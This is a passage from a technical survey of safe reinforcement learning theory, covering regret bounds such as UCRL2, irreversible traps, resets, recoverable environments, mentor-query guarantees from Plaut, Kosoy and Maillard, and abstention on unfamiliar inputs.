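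$$|\tilde r-\hat r|\le\sqrt{\frac{7\ln(2SAt/\delta)}{2N}},\qquad \|\tilde p-\hat p\|_1\le\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2At/\delta)}{N}}$$

3. **Plan optimistically.** Among all these processes and all policies, it looks for the combination with the highest average reward. In the calculation, each action gets its highest plausible reward, and as much probability as the limits allow moves to the best next state.
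4. **Act.** It follows the resulting policy until it has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then it starts a new episode.

The algorithm treats an action it has never tried as having $N=1$, which makes the limits so wide that almost anything is plausible. The limits narrow slowly as it tries the action more. With the robot's four states and two actions and $\delta=0.05$, if the robot has tried an action 10,000 times in the first 100,000 steps, the limits are still about 0.08 for its reward and 0.30 for its transition probabilities.

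The rule for ending episodes keeps the agent from changing its plan too often, since each change can require up to $D$ steps of travel. In a million steps, the robot changes its plan at most 159 times.

### What the bounds are worth

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps, from any starting state, is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)}$$

For the robot with the working loop, the regret bound is $408\sqrt{2T\ln(20T)}$. After a million steps, this is about 2.4 million, but regret can't exceed one per step, so the actual total is at most a million. The bound falls below $T$ only after about 6.2 million steps, or 72 days at one step per second. Guaranteeing an average regret below 0.1 per step takes about 780 million steps, or 25 years. These figures describe the proof rather than the algorithm's likely performance, but the theorem gives no useful assurance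 about a small robot in its first two months.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in its dependence on $T$. For any algorithm, if $S$ and $A$ are at least 10, $D\ge 20\log_A S$ and $T\ge DSA$, there is a process in which the expected regret is at least

$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$$

The hard case consists of many pairs of states. In each pair, one state gives a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. Every action switches between the two states with probability $4/D$, except that one action in one pair is slightly more likely to lead from the bad state to the good one. The agent has to find this action, and its only evidence is how often each action causes a switch, which rarely happens.

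With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and a million steps, the lower bound is 671 and the upper bound (for $\delta=0.05$) is about 88 million. Most of this gap comes from the constants, since the rates differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, which is about 14 here.

### Why optimism works, and when it is ruinous

The true process is very probably in the confidence set. When it is, the reward predicted for the optimistic plan is at least what the best policy really earns, apart from a small calculation error. If the agent earns the predicted reward, it has almost no regret. If it earns less, it relied on a wrong estimate for some action, and trying that action has improved the estimate.

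The diameter limits the reward lost to each wrong estimate. In the optimistic model, the values of any two states differ by at most $D$ units of reward, since the agent could travel from the worse state to the better one in $D$ steps on average. The agent therefore loses at most about $D$ times the size of an error in the transition probabilities. The errors shrink like $\sqrt{S/N}$, and adding up the losses over $SA$ combinations of state and action and $T$ steps gives the bound's $D\sqrt S\cdot\sqrt{SAT} = DS\sqrt{AT}$.

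With a trap, $D$ is infinite, so this argument fails, and the algorithm's behaviour becomes dangerous. While the robot at the packing table knows nothing about the cellar, the confidence set includes processes in which the cellar gives a reward of 1 and has an exit, so UCRL2 sends the robot down. The robot learns that it was wrong, but it can't leave the cellar to use that knowledge. As Liaw and Plaut put it, optimism effectively assumes that later gains can offset early mistakes.

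UCRL2 can fail even when the unreachable state is harmless. Suppose the robot's map includes an attic that no action leads to. The algorithm plans as if the attic gives a reward of 1 and each action has a tiny chance of leading there. No finite number of failed attempts to reach it rules out a small enough chance, and Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm then fails to find the best policy. They describe a modified version that treats unseen transitions as impossible and keeps testing rarely tried actions, but its regret bound has a large added constant.

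### Resets

Another way to make mistakes reversible is to return the agent to its starting state every $H$ steps. A bad action then loses at most $H$ units of reward, even in a process full of traps. If somebody carries the robot back to the dock every 100 steps, it can't lose more than 60 units of reward by visiting the cellar. Liaw and Plaut note that a bandit has no state to damage, so bounded expected rewards are enough to limit the loss from a bad action.

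Resets also change which policy is best. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one per step. A direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, and the safe route earns 80.

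If a new robot is available for every trip, the direct route is better. Without replacements, a robot on that route makes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, earning 8,910 points. The cautious robot passes this total on its 112th trip. A learner with a perfect regret guarantee in training with resets could therefore learn the wrong route for operating without resets.

### Bayesian agents with a growing horizon

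A Bayesian agent has a much better guarantee in communicating processes than AIXI has in all computable environments. A Bayes-optimal policy reaches the optimal average reward in every environment in a class if any policy does, so Hutter only needs to give one such policy for communicating processes, even a crude one.

Under his policy for a run of $m$ steps, the agent acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. Exploration takes up a fraction $m^{-1/3}$ of the run. The estimates are off by about one over the square root of the number of exploratory steps, which is also $m^{-1/3}$. In a run of a million steps, the agent explores for 10,000, and the losses from exploration and from estimation error are each on the order of 1%.

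The constants can be enormous, because random actions can take a long time to reach some states. For a deterministic process with 20 states and two actions, the proof guarantees only about one observation of each transition per 21 million random steps, on average. Hutter did not try to optimize the constants, since he only needed the loss to go to zero.

For an agent that discounts future rewards, the theorem also requires a horizon that grows without limit. If the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$, an agent at step $k$ gives half of its remaining weight to roughly the next $k$ steps. The agent therefore looks further ahead as it ages, and exploring a finite process takes up a shrinking share of the remaining weight. The usual discount factor of 0.99 does not meet the requirement, because it always puts half of the remaining weight on the next 69 steps.

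*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that a dogmatic prior can still stop an agent with a bounded horizon from learning, even if the agent considers only communicating processes. These processes can't contain a permanent hell, but they can contain one that lasts 10,000 steps, and an agent that looks 69 steps ahead has as much reason to avoid that as a permanent one.

### Environments with unlimited memory

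In a Markov decision process, once an agent returns to an earlier state, its actions since then have no further effect. Most real environments keep some record of the past, so an exact return is impossible. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, allow environments that may depend on the entire history and require only that the agent can get back to high rewards.

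An environment is recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy can still reach the best long-run average reward. For any countable class of recoverable environments, one policy is guaranteed to come as close as desired to the best average infinitely often in each environment, though its average may fall in between.

To keep the average high, the agent also has to be able to recover quickly. Imagine that agent $X$ has taken $k$ possibly bad actions and then discovers the true environment, while agent $Y$ has acted optimally from the start. Let $R_X$ and $R_Y$ be their rewards over the next $n$ steps. The environment is value-stable if, for every history,

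$$P\big(R_Y-R_X>d(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\big)\le\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$$

where $d(k,\varepsilon)/k$ goes to zero as $k$ grows, and the probabilities $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ have a finite sum over $n$. So a thousand mistakes may cost much more to repair than ten, but the cost per mistake has to vanish. Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, some policy reaches the best average reward in all of them. All finite communicating processes are value-stable.

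The policy keeps a current hypothesis about the environment and acts on it. From time to time it tries another hypothesis that predicts a higher average reward. Each trial ends when the reward comes close to the prediction or the evidence counts against one of the two hypotheses. Value-stability keeps the reward lost to these trials small compared with the time already spent.

A simple example shows why slow recovery is not enough. Action $a$ always gives a reward of 1. In the first environment, action $b$ always gives 0. In each of the others, $b$ gives 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has ever taken $a$, provided that it has taken $a$ at least $s$ times, where $s$ differs between environments. An agent that has taken $a$ a thousand times must therefore give up at least a thousand rewards to test $b$. To succeed for every $s$, it has to repeat such tests forever.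 In the first environment, each test pulls its average reward down to 1/2 or less. Yet every mistake in these environments can be undone, in about as many steps as the agent has already taken.

Ryabko and Hutter also consider environments with traps. Under a similar condition on the speed of recovery, an agent can secure the average reward that remains attainable after the worst possible history. For the robot with the missing arrow, this is the average reward it can get in the cellar. The guarantee is therefore useful if that average is 0.4, but not if it is zero.

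These theorems cover a far wider range of environments than UCRL2's bound, but they are limit results with no rate of learning.

### Weaker assumptions in recent work

Later work on finite processes has relaxed the requirement that every state be reachable. In a weakly communicating process, the agent leaves some states for good whatever it does, and all the other states can be reached from one another. An example is a robot that starts in a shipping crate and never returns to it.

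*REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) extended regret bounds to such processes by replacing the diameter with the bias span, which is the most that the choice of starting state can change total reward under an optimal policy. In the four-place loop with a worthless cellar, an agent that starts in the cellar instead of at the table loses three steps' worth of reward at 0.6 per step, so the span is 1.8. The span is never larger than the diameter, and it stays finite in weakly communicating processes.

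Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, reach the best possible regret rate, $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}\cdot SAT}$ up to logarithms, where $\mathrm{sp}$ is the bias span. An efficient algorithm from 2024 already had this rate, but its proof applies only after $\mathrm{sp}^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ steps, which is about $4.5\times10^{32}$ for the robot. The new algorithm's proof applies after $\mathrm{sp}^2S^3A$ steps, or about 415 (both figures leave out constants and logarithms). In processes without randomness, the new algorithm's regret hardly grows with time.

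A different kind of theorem describes how regret grows with $T$ in one particular process. Two papers replace the ergodic condition in such theorems with the communicating one. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives the smallest possible constant in front of $\ln T$ in the regret, and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm that attains it.

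*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that no efficient learner can achieve logarithmic regret if some states may be unreachable and the agent has no prior knowledge of the bias span. The agent can't distinguish a good state that is unreachable from one that takes a very long time to reach, so it must keep exploring.

All of this work still assumes that mistakes can be undone. In a weakly communicating process, the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, so no action can lower it. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) describes weak communication as one of the most general settings with positive results. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), which adds constraints to the agent's task, considers extending its results to multichain processes, which can contain traps. It describes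 this as harder because its proof needs a policy that keeps the agent in a single connected group of states, and a multichain process may have no such policy.

### Are mistakes reversible in practice?

In many tasks, mistakes can be undone. A chess program can start another game, a simulator can restore an earlier state, and a website that shows the wrong advertisement loses one click. Baumann and colleagues note that even when some policies lead to bad states, an agent can do well if it can get back from any state to where the best policy operates. Requiring caution in tasks like these would only slow learning.

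In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that researchers present reachability as "a harmless technical assumption" when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Most physical systems would break before an algorithm that relies on this assumption had explored them properly. A robot helicopter can't recover on its own from a crash, and a skier has to avoid valleys without a lift.

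One reply is to do all the learning in a laboratory, where every error is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues object that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations after deployment, and that models often behave unpredictably in them. This objection is strong for a surgical robot or an agent with internet access, but weaker for a machine with a narrow task and a simulator that covers nearly everything it will encounter.

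Moldovan and Abbeel propose making the assumption true by restricting the agent's behaviour. The agent may use only exploration policies from which it could return home, if recalled, with at least a chosen probability. This requires a single return policy that works in enough of the processes the agent considers possible, not just a safe route in each of them. If the way back is equally likely to be the upper or the lower path, and the wrong one is fatal, a safe route certainly exists but the agent has only an even chance of taking it.

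Deciding whether any policy meets this standard is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the standard with a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, though it rules out some safe exploration. In their experiments, which include exploring Martian terrain, their method explored better than classical exploration methods. But it calculates the probability of a safe return from the agent's beliefs about the process, so a helicopter with a badly wrong prior could meet the condition and still crash.

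## Guarantees that rely on a mentor

Moldovan and Abbeel's helicopter can crash because it judges safety by its own beliefs. An agent can get better information without risk by asking someone who already knows what is safe, such as the backup driver in an autonomous car or the doctor supervising an AI surgeon. Benjamin Plaut and his co-authors proved that an agent with such help can have a guarantee even when errors can't be undone, and that the share of steps on which it needs help shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows. Their proofs also assume that advice for one situation is nearly right for similar ones.

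### Queries, the mentor and local generalization

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that receives an input $x_t$ in each round, such as an X-ray image. The agent either chooses an action itself or queries the mentor. A query reveals the action that the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ gives for that input, and the agent takes it. The mentor's policy is fixed but may be suboptimal.

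The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ of an action $y_t$ is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round. The agent never sees this number, because in reality people only find out whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It can therefore learn only from the mentor's answers, which would be useless for new inputs if inputs had nothing to do with one another. Plaut and colleagues rule this out with an assumption they call local generalization. For some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

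$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\ \le\ L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Both terms are payoffs for the input $x$, the first from the mentor's action for $x$ and the second from the mentor's action for $x'$. For example, if a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, an otherwise similar spot of 3.1 mm is probably safe too. With $L=0.02$ per millimetre, reusing the advice for the larger spot lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

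Whether the assumption holds can depend on how inputs are encoded as points in space. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, size in millimetres is a poor encoding, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or the encoding, but it must be able to measure how far the current input is from earlier inputs it asked about.

### Why total regret has to vanish

The agent's objective is the product of its payoffs. This equals its chance of survival even if the risks in different rounds are related, because each payoff is a probability given that no catastrophe has happened yet. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the difference between the logarithms of the mentor's product and the agent's:

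$$R_T=\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

If the regret is 0.01, the agent's chance of survival is 99% of the mentor's, and if it is 1, the agent's chance is 37% of the mentor's. With a regret of $\sqrt T$, which counts as a success in most of online learning, the agent's chance after 10,000 rounds would be $e^{-100}$ times the mentor's. So the total regret has to go to zero for the agent's chance of survival to approach the mentor's.

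The theorem compares total regret across runs of different lengths. Within a single run, regret relative to an optimal mentor can't fall. But an agent set up for a million rounds asks the mentor about inputs that an agent set up for a thousand would treat as familiar, so its total regret after a million rounds can be lower than the other agent's after a thousand.

### Constant supervision or near-certain catastrophe

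A mentor and local generalization are not enough on their own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's number of queries grows more slowly than $T$, its worst-case regret grows without limit. If it makes at most $Q$ queries on average, the worst-case regret is at least of the order of

$$L\sqrt{\frac{T}{Q+1}}$$

Even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, the agent's worst-case chance of survival goes to zero as $T$ grows.

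The proof uses inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and two possible actions. If there are a million rounds, the agent makes 10,000 queries, and $L=1$, the proof divides the inputs into 100,000 equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, and the payoff of the other dips below 1 by an average of 1/400,000. Both actions are safe at the borders between sections, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

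An answer about one section gives no information about any other, and the agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections. It can only guess in those sections, so it is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Its regret is about 1.1, which leaves it a 32% chance of survival. If the number of queries grows as $T^{2/3}$, then a run of a trillion rounds includes 100 million queries, and the agent's chance of survival is about 4 in a million.

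This is the same difficulty as in the no-free-lunch theorems. The mentor's policy could be any pattern of safe actions across the sections, so what the agent has seen in some sections doesn't help it in the others.

### What makes a mentor learnable

The agent therefore has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is not too rich. Plaut and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough.

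One is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force the best deterministic learner to make, if the adversary picks each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers and some policy in the class answers every input correctly. A class of 1,000 policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most 9, because a learner can always follow the majority of the policies that have not yet been wrong, and each mistake then rules out at least half of them.

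Some very simple classes fail this test. Suppose the mentor operates on any spot larger than some threshold, which could be any real number between 0 and 1. An adversary can ask about the middle of the range in which the threshold may still lie and declare the learner's answer wrong. Half of the range remains after each mistake, so the adversary can repeat this forever. But the VC dimension of this class is only 1, since no threshold leads the mentor to operate on a small spot and ignore a larger one.

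The other condition therefore combines a finite VC dimension with smoothed inputs. The adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input instead of the input itself, and the probability of any set of inputs can be at most $1/\sigma$ times the set's share of the whole space. With $\sigma=0.1$, after the adversary has halved the range twenty times, the next input falls in the remaining range with a probability of at most about 1 in 100,000, so the trick stops working. Plaut and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension is enough without smoothing for some classes, but they leave open whether it always is.

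If the inputs have $n$ dimensions and the class has dimension $d$ (Littlestone or VC), their algorithm has an expected regret of the order of

$$\frac{dL}{\sigma\mu_0}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$$

where $\mu_0$ is the lowest payoff the mentor ever gets, and the factor $\sigma$ disappears in the Littlestone case. The number of queries grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, leaving out logarithms and other factors, so the share of rounds with a query also goes to zero. These are the same conditions that make ordinary online learning possible. As the slides by Plaut and colleagues put it, a class that is learnable without catastrophic risk is also learnable with it, given a mentor and the ability to transfer knowledge between similar inputs.

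### How the agent decides when to ask

The algorithm runs Hedge, a version of the exponential weighting that Schurz recommends, on a finite list of policies that approximates the mentor's class. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks up that policy's action for the current input.
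3. It then looks for a similar input for which the mentor chose that same action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks for help. If there is one, it takes the action.

Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance test limits the loss from each one. If the agent takes an action that the mentor chose for an input at distance $\rho$ from the current one, local generalization limits the loss to $L\rho$. For one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance threshold is 0.0001 and the agent makes about 100 mistakes, so total regret is about $0.01L$. The agent queries the mentor about 100,000 times at random to train Hedge, and about 10,000 more times because an input is unfamiliar.

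The test has to consider the action as well as the input, because a nearby input where the mentor acted differently is no evidence that the agent's action is safe. This complicates the proof. The agent may query two inputs that are very close together, so the number of well-separated points that fit into the space does not alone limit the number of queries. Plaut and colleagues bound the extra queries by the number of mistakes, which Hedge already keeps low.

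The algorithm can need an extremely large amount of computing time. The time per round is at least proportional to the length of the list of policies, and under the smoothness condition the proof allows the list to contain up to $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ of them. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, as in this example, that is 410,000 policies for $d=1$ and about $10^{28}$ for $d=5$.

### From survival to reward in three reductions

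The first paper ended with the question of whether an agent that avoids catastrophe could also earn high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible moves and no resets, while its regret and number of queries both grow more slowly than $T$. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues show that it can. They use three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

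**From full feedback to occasional feedback.** The easiest problem is to predict the mentor's action when the mentor reveals it after every round. If the class has Littlestone dimension $d$ and contains the mentor's policy, some learner makes at most $d$ mistakes. Now let the agent query at random, $k$ times on average in $T$ rounds, and train the learner only on those rounds. The expected number of mistakes rises to at most

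$$\frac{T}{k}\,d$$

because the agent may repeat a mistake until a query happens to reveal it. With a million rounds, 31,600 queries and $d=5$, this is about 158 mistakes. The reduction also works for learners whose mistakes grow like $\sqrt T$, but their bounds are too weak to give the final result.

**From few mistakes to few catastrophes.** The agent follows this learner in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones, using the same distance test as before to tell them apart. If the test's threshold is $\varepsilon$ and the learner makes $M$ mistakes, the total loss is at most $L\varepsilon M$. This result holds for any suitable learner, whereas the first paper's proof covered only one algorithm.

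**From few catastrophes to high reward.** The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. In a Markov decision process, the agent's actions determine which states it reaches, so Plaut and colleagues compare two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. An agent that goes to hell while its mentor goes to heaven has a regret of $T-1$. Let $s^m_t$ be the mentor's state at step $t$, and $s_t$ the agent's. The regret is the sum of two parts:

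$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\big]}_{\text{the agent is in worse states}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{the agent acts worse in its states}}$$

For a self-driving car, the first part is the loss from being in a ditch that the mentor would have avoided. The second is the loss from driving worse than the mentor would from the same position.

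To bound the first part, Plaut and colleagues apply the catastrophe guarantee to payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving between states. They can choose these payoffs after the run, because an agent that never sees payoffs behaves in the same way whatever they are. If the total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most $R$, the probability that the agent is in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most about $R$ at each step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the cost over $T$ steps is at most $TR$. The second part adds at most $R$ if rewards also generalize locally, which gives

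$$\text{regret in reward}\ \le\ (T+1)\,R$$

One mistake can reduce the total reward by up to $T$ units, so $R$ has to go to zero. A small constant $R$ would still allow linear regret.

The authors set $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes is $T/k=T^{1/(2n+2)}$, which makes $R$ about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Multiplying by $T$ gives a regret in reward of

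$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

and the number of queries grows at the same rate. The states must still meet one of the two conditions on the mentor's class. Under the smoothness condition, this restricts the environment, because no action may lead with high probability to states that a fixed baseline distribution makes rare.

### The price of many dimensions

The exponent is below 1 for every $n$, so average regret goes to zero, but for large $n$ it does so extremely slowly. These are the figures with constants and logarithms left out:

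| Dimensions | Average regret after a million steps | Steps until average regret is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 0.10 | $10^6$ |
| 5 | 0.32 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 0.53 | $10^{22}$ |

With ten dimensions, the mentor is still answering on about half of the steps after a million, and halving the average regret takes about 4 million times as long. Ten is a small number of dimensions for a robot with a camera. Learning takes this long because the agent has to cover the space with queries, and covering an $n$-dimensional space to within a distance $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-n}$ of them. Irreversibility isn't the cause, since Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinite processes in which the agent can recover from every error, has exactly the same exponent. They expect that starting with recorded examples could greatly improve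 their own bound, and they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The agent also has to measure the distance between states perfectly, so it must always recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. No existing method can do that. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Plaut and colleagues, 2024) tests several imperfect methods in CoinRun, a video game in which trained agents often pursue the wrong goal once the levels differ from those in training. Asking for help improved performance consistently. A summary by CHAI (2024), a research centre at Berkeley, describes the answer as "mostly yes" but adds that current methods have substantial weaknesses.

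### Learning to surpass the advisor

The agents in both Plaut papers have no guarantee of doing better than their mentors. They learn nothing about rewards, so they can only imitate. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent's regret is relative to the optimal policy, even if the advisor is far from optimal.

Kosoy calls an advisor "sane" if it never enters a trap and its probability of acting optimally is above a set minimum. In a bandit with ten arms, no action is a trap, so an advisor that picks arms at random is sane if that minimum is below 1/10. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would never reach a good average reward, but the average reward of Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible.

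The agent starts by assigning equal probability to $N$ hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals it picks one by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, it takes the action, which can't lead into a trap because a sane advisor never takes one that does. Otherwise it delegates the step to the advisor and updates its beliefs on what the advisor did. In the Heaven or Hell problem, one delegated step would refute the wrong hypothesis, because the advisor would never have taken that action if it led to hell.

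Each delegated step yields at least a certain expected amount of information about which hypothesis is true. The agent initially lacks only $\ln N$ units of information, so the expected number of delegated steps is limited. Ignoring all other factors, Kosoy's bounds allow about 100 delegations and an average regret of 0.01 over a time scale of $10^8$ steps. But those factors can be large. With 100 hypotheses, the dependence on $N$ alone multiplies both figures by about 1,000, which makes the regret bound useless at that time scale.

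Some risk of a trap remains because the agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, and it might drop the true one. The probability of that is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or about 0.1% for $N = 100$ hypotheses and $\eta = 0.00001$. If the agent never dropped hypotheses, it would have to delegate to the mentor over every remote possibility.

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) replaces advice with demonstrations. The agent specifies a policy and requests a roll-out, which shows what happens when that policy runs from the current state. In a large class of processes with traps, the algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T$ and needs only about $\log T$ steps of roll-outs. It also outperformed UCRL2's predecessor and other standard algorithms in small grid worlds. But Plaut and colleagues note that the bounds depend on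 how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both regret and roll-outs grow in proportion to $T$.

| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Maillard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State space | Infinite, with a measure of distance | Finite | Finite |
| Prior | None, but the agent knows a class containing the mentor's policy | Uniform over $N$ hypotheses, including the true one | None |
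| Quality of the help | Any mentor, but the guarantee is only as good as the mentor | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Roll-outs of any policy the agent specifies |
| Can the agent surpass the mentor? | No guarantee that it will | Yes, it approaches the optimum | There is no mentor's policy to surpass |

Roll-outs don't require a wise mentor, but they do require a way to try out a dangerous policy harmlessly, such as an accurate simulator. Kosoy was motivated by tasks like surgery or rescue work, where a simulator may not capture everything that matters.

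### Does the guarantee only move the problem to the mentor?

One objection to these guarantees is that the mentor still has to know which actions are safe. If the mentor chooses hell in the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that follows the mentor has zero regret. If the mentor would probably cause a catastrophe over a long run, an agent with vanishing regret is not guaranteed to do any better.

Plaut and colleagues accept that the Heaven or Hell problem applies to their work. They argue that a mentor is a natural and practical alternative where resets or reversible errors are unrealistic, because many high-stakes systems already work alongside people. They also argue that such systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists for some application, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether".

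This is a good answer for driving or routine surgery, where experienced people already meet a standard that society accepts. The guarantee is useful there because the agent takes over the work at nearly the same level of risk and needs the expert for a shrinking share of it. The answer is much weaker for tasks that no human can do safely, or that happen too fast for anyone to be consulted. Advising against those applications concedes that the theorem doesn't help with them.

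Kosoy's agent can use a less skilled advisor, but that advisor must never enter a trap, which is a stricter requirement than any in the Plaut papers. Even an excellent surgeon has some chance of making a fatal mistake. In the Plaut papers, a small risk of this kind carries over to the agent, but it would undermine the safety check in Kosoy's proof, which relies on every action the advisor might take being safe.

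A mentor may also be unavailable. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without one might learn caution from bad but not catastrophic experiences, as someone who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards. Their model doesn't cover this kind of learning.

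## Guarantees that rely on caution about the unfamiliar

An agent without a mentor can still avoid what it does not understand. If disasters come only from actions nobody has tried, an agent that sticks to familiar actions will avoid disasters, including those its designers never listed. Theorems based on this idea need a definition of "unfamiliar" and a safe alternative for the agent to fall back on.

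### Committing and abstaining

Liaw and Plaut study this idea with an agent that can commit or abstain. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x$, a point in $n$-dimensional space, before choosing. If it commits, it follows a policy it learned earlier and receives a noisy reward whose average $r(x)$ is at most 1 but has no lower limit. If it abstains, it earns 0 and learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

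The origin of the space stands for familiar inputs, and distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. Liaw and Plaut assume that $r(0)>0$, so that the policy works where the agent learned it, and that for some constant $L$

$$|r(x)-r(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

With $L=0.5$ and a reward of 0.8 at the origin, committing is sure to earn a positive reward at any distance below 1.6. At a distance of 100, the reward could be as low as $-49.2$. This assumption resembles the local generalization that mentor-based guarantees rely on, but it concerns the rewards of one fixed policy.

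Two impossibility theorems show how much caution the agent needs and what caution cannot do. The first is about an agent that always commits in the first round, much as standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every arm. Let $r(x)=1-L\|x\|$. The agent's expected regret is then at least

$$L\,\mathbb E\|x\|-1$$

which is infinite if the inputs have an infinite average distance from the origin. For example, suppose the chance of an input at distance $R$ or more is $1/R$, for every $R\ge1$. Nine inputs in ten are closer than 10, but the range from 10 to 100 adds about 2.3 to the average distance, and so does every further tenfold range. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first reckless step does not help. If the average distance is finite, however, one reckless step costs at most $L$ times that average.

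The second theorem covers every agent. Suppose all inputs in a run of $T$ rounds lie at distance $T$ from the origin. In one world, committing always earns 1. In the other, it earns $1-L\|x\|$, which is $1-LT$ at that distance. The worlds agree at the origin and abstaining reveals nothing, so the agent has the same probability $p$ of ever committing in both. Its expected regret is at least $(1-p)T$ in the first world and at least $p(LT-1)$ in the second. The average of these is at least

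$$\tfrac12\min(T,\;LT-1)$$

so regret is linear in at least one of the worlds. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with the option of staying out, and an agent that stays out gives up heaven.

### How far the agent ventures

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and abstains on every input outside it, except in a thin margin at its edge. It divides the ball into small cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and keeps an average of the rewards it has seen in each. It commits in a cube until the average is so low that committing there must be harmful, even allowing for noise and variation within the cube. After that, it always abstains there.

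Inside the ball, then, the agent gives every cube the benefit of the doubt, as UCRL2 does with untried actions. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, its expected regret is of the order of

$$(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{1-1/(n+2)}+T\,\bar\nu(\ln T)$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\bar\nu(R)$ is the probability of an input at distance $R$ or more. The second term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside the ball. It grows more slowly than $T$ for any fixed distribution, but sometimes only just. In the example where $\bar\nu(R)=1/R$, the agent abstains on about 7% of inputs in a run of a million rounds and still on 3.6% in a run of a trillion.

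The first term also shrinks slowly relative to $T$. For one-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants, it is more than $T$ at a million rounds, $0.43T$ at a billion, and $0.08T$ at a trillion. The algorithm must also know $L$ and $\sigma$ in advance.

A weakness of the model is that what it counts as irreparable depends on the length of the run. The ball's radius grows from 13.8 for a million rounds to 20.7 for a billion, so an agent with a longer run ahead takes larger risks. A single commitment near the edge can lose about $L\ln T$, which is small compared with $T$. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any given error stops being catastrophic once $T$ is large enough. This makes sense for a trading program whose losses are sums of money, but much less sense for a surgical robot, because a patient's death does not become more acceptable when the hospital plans more operations.

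### When doing nothing does harm

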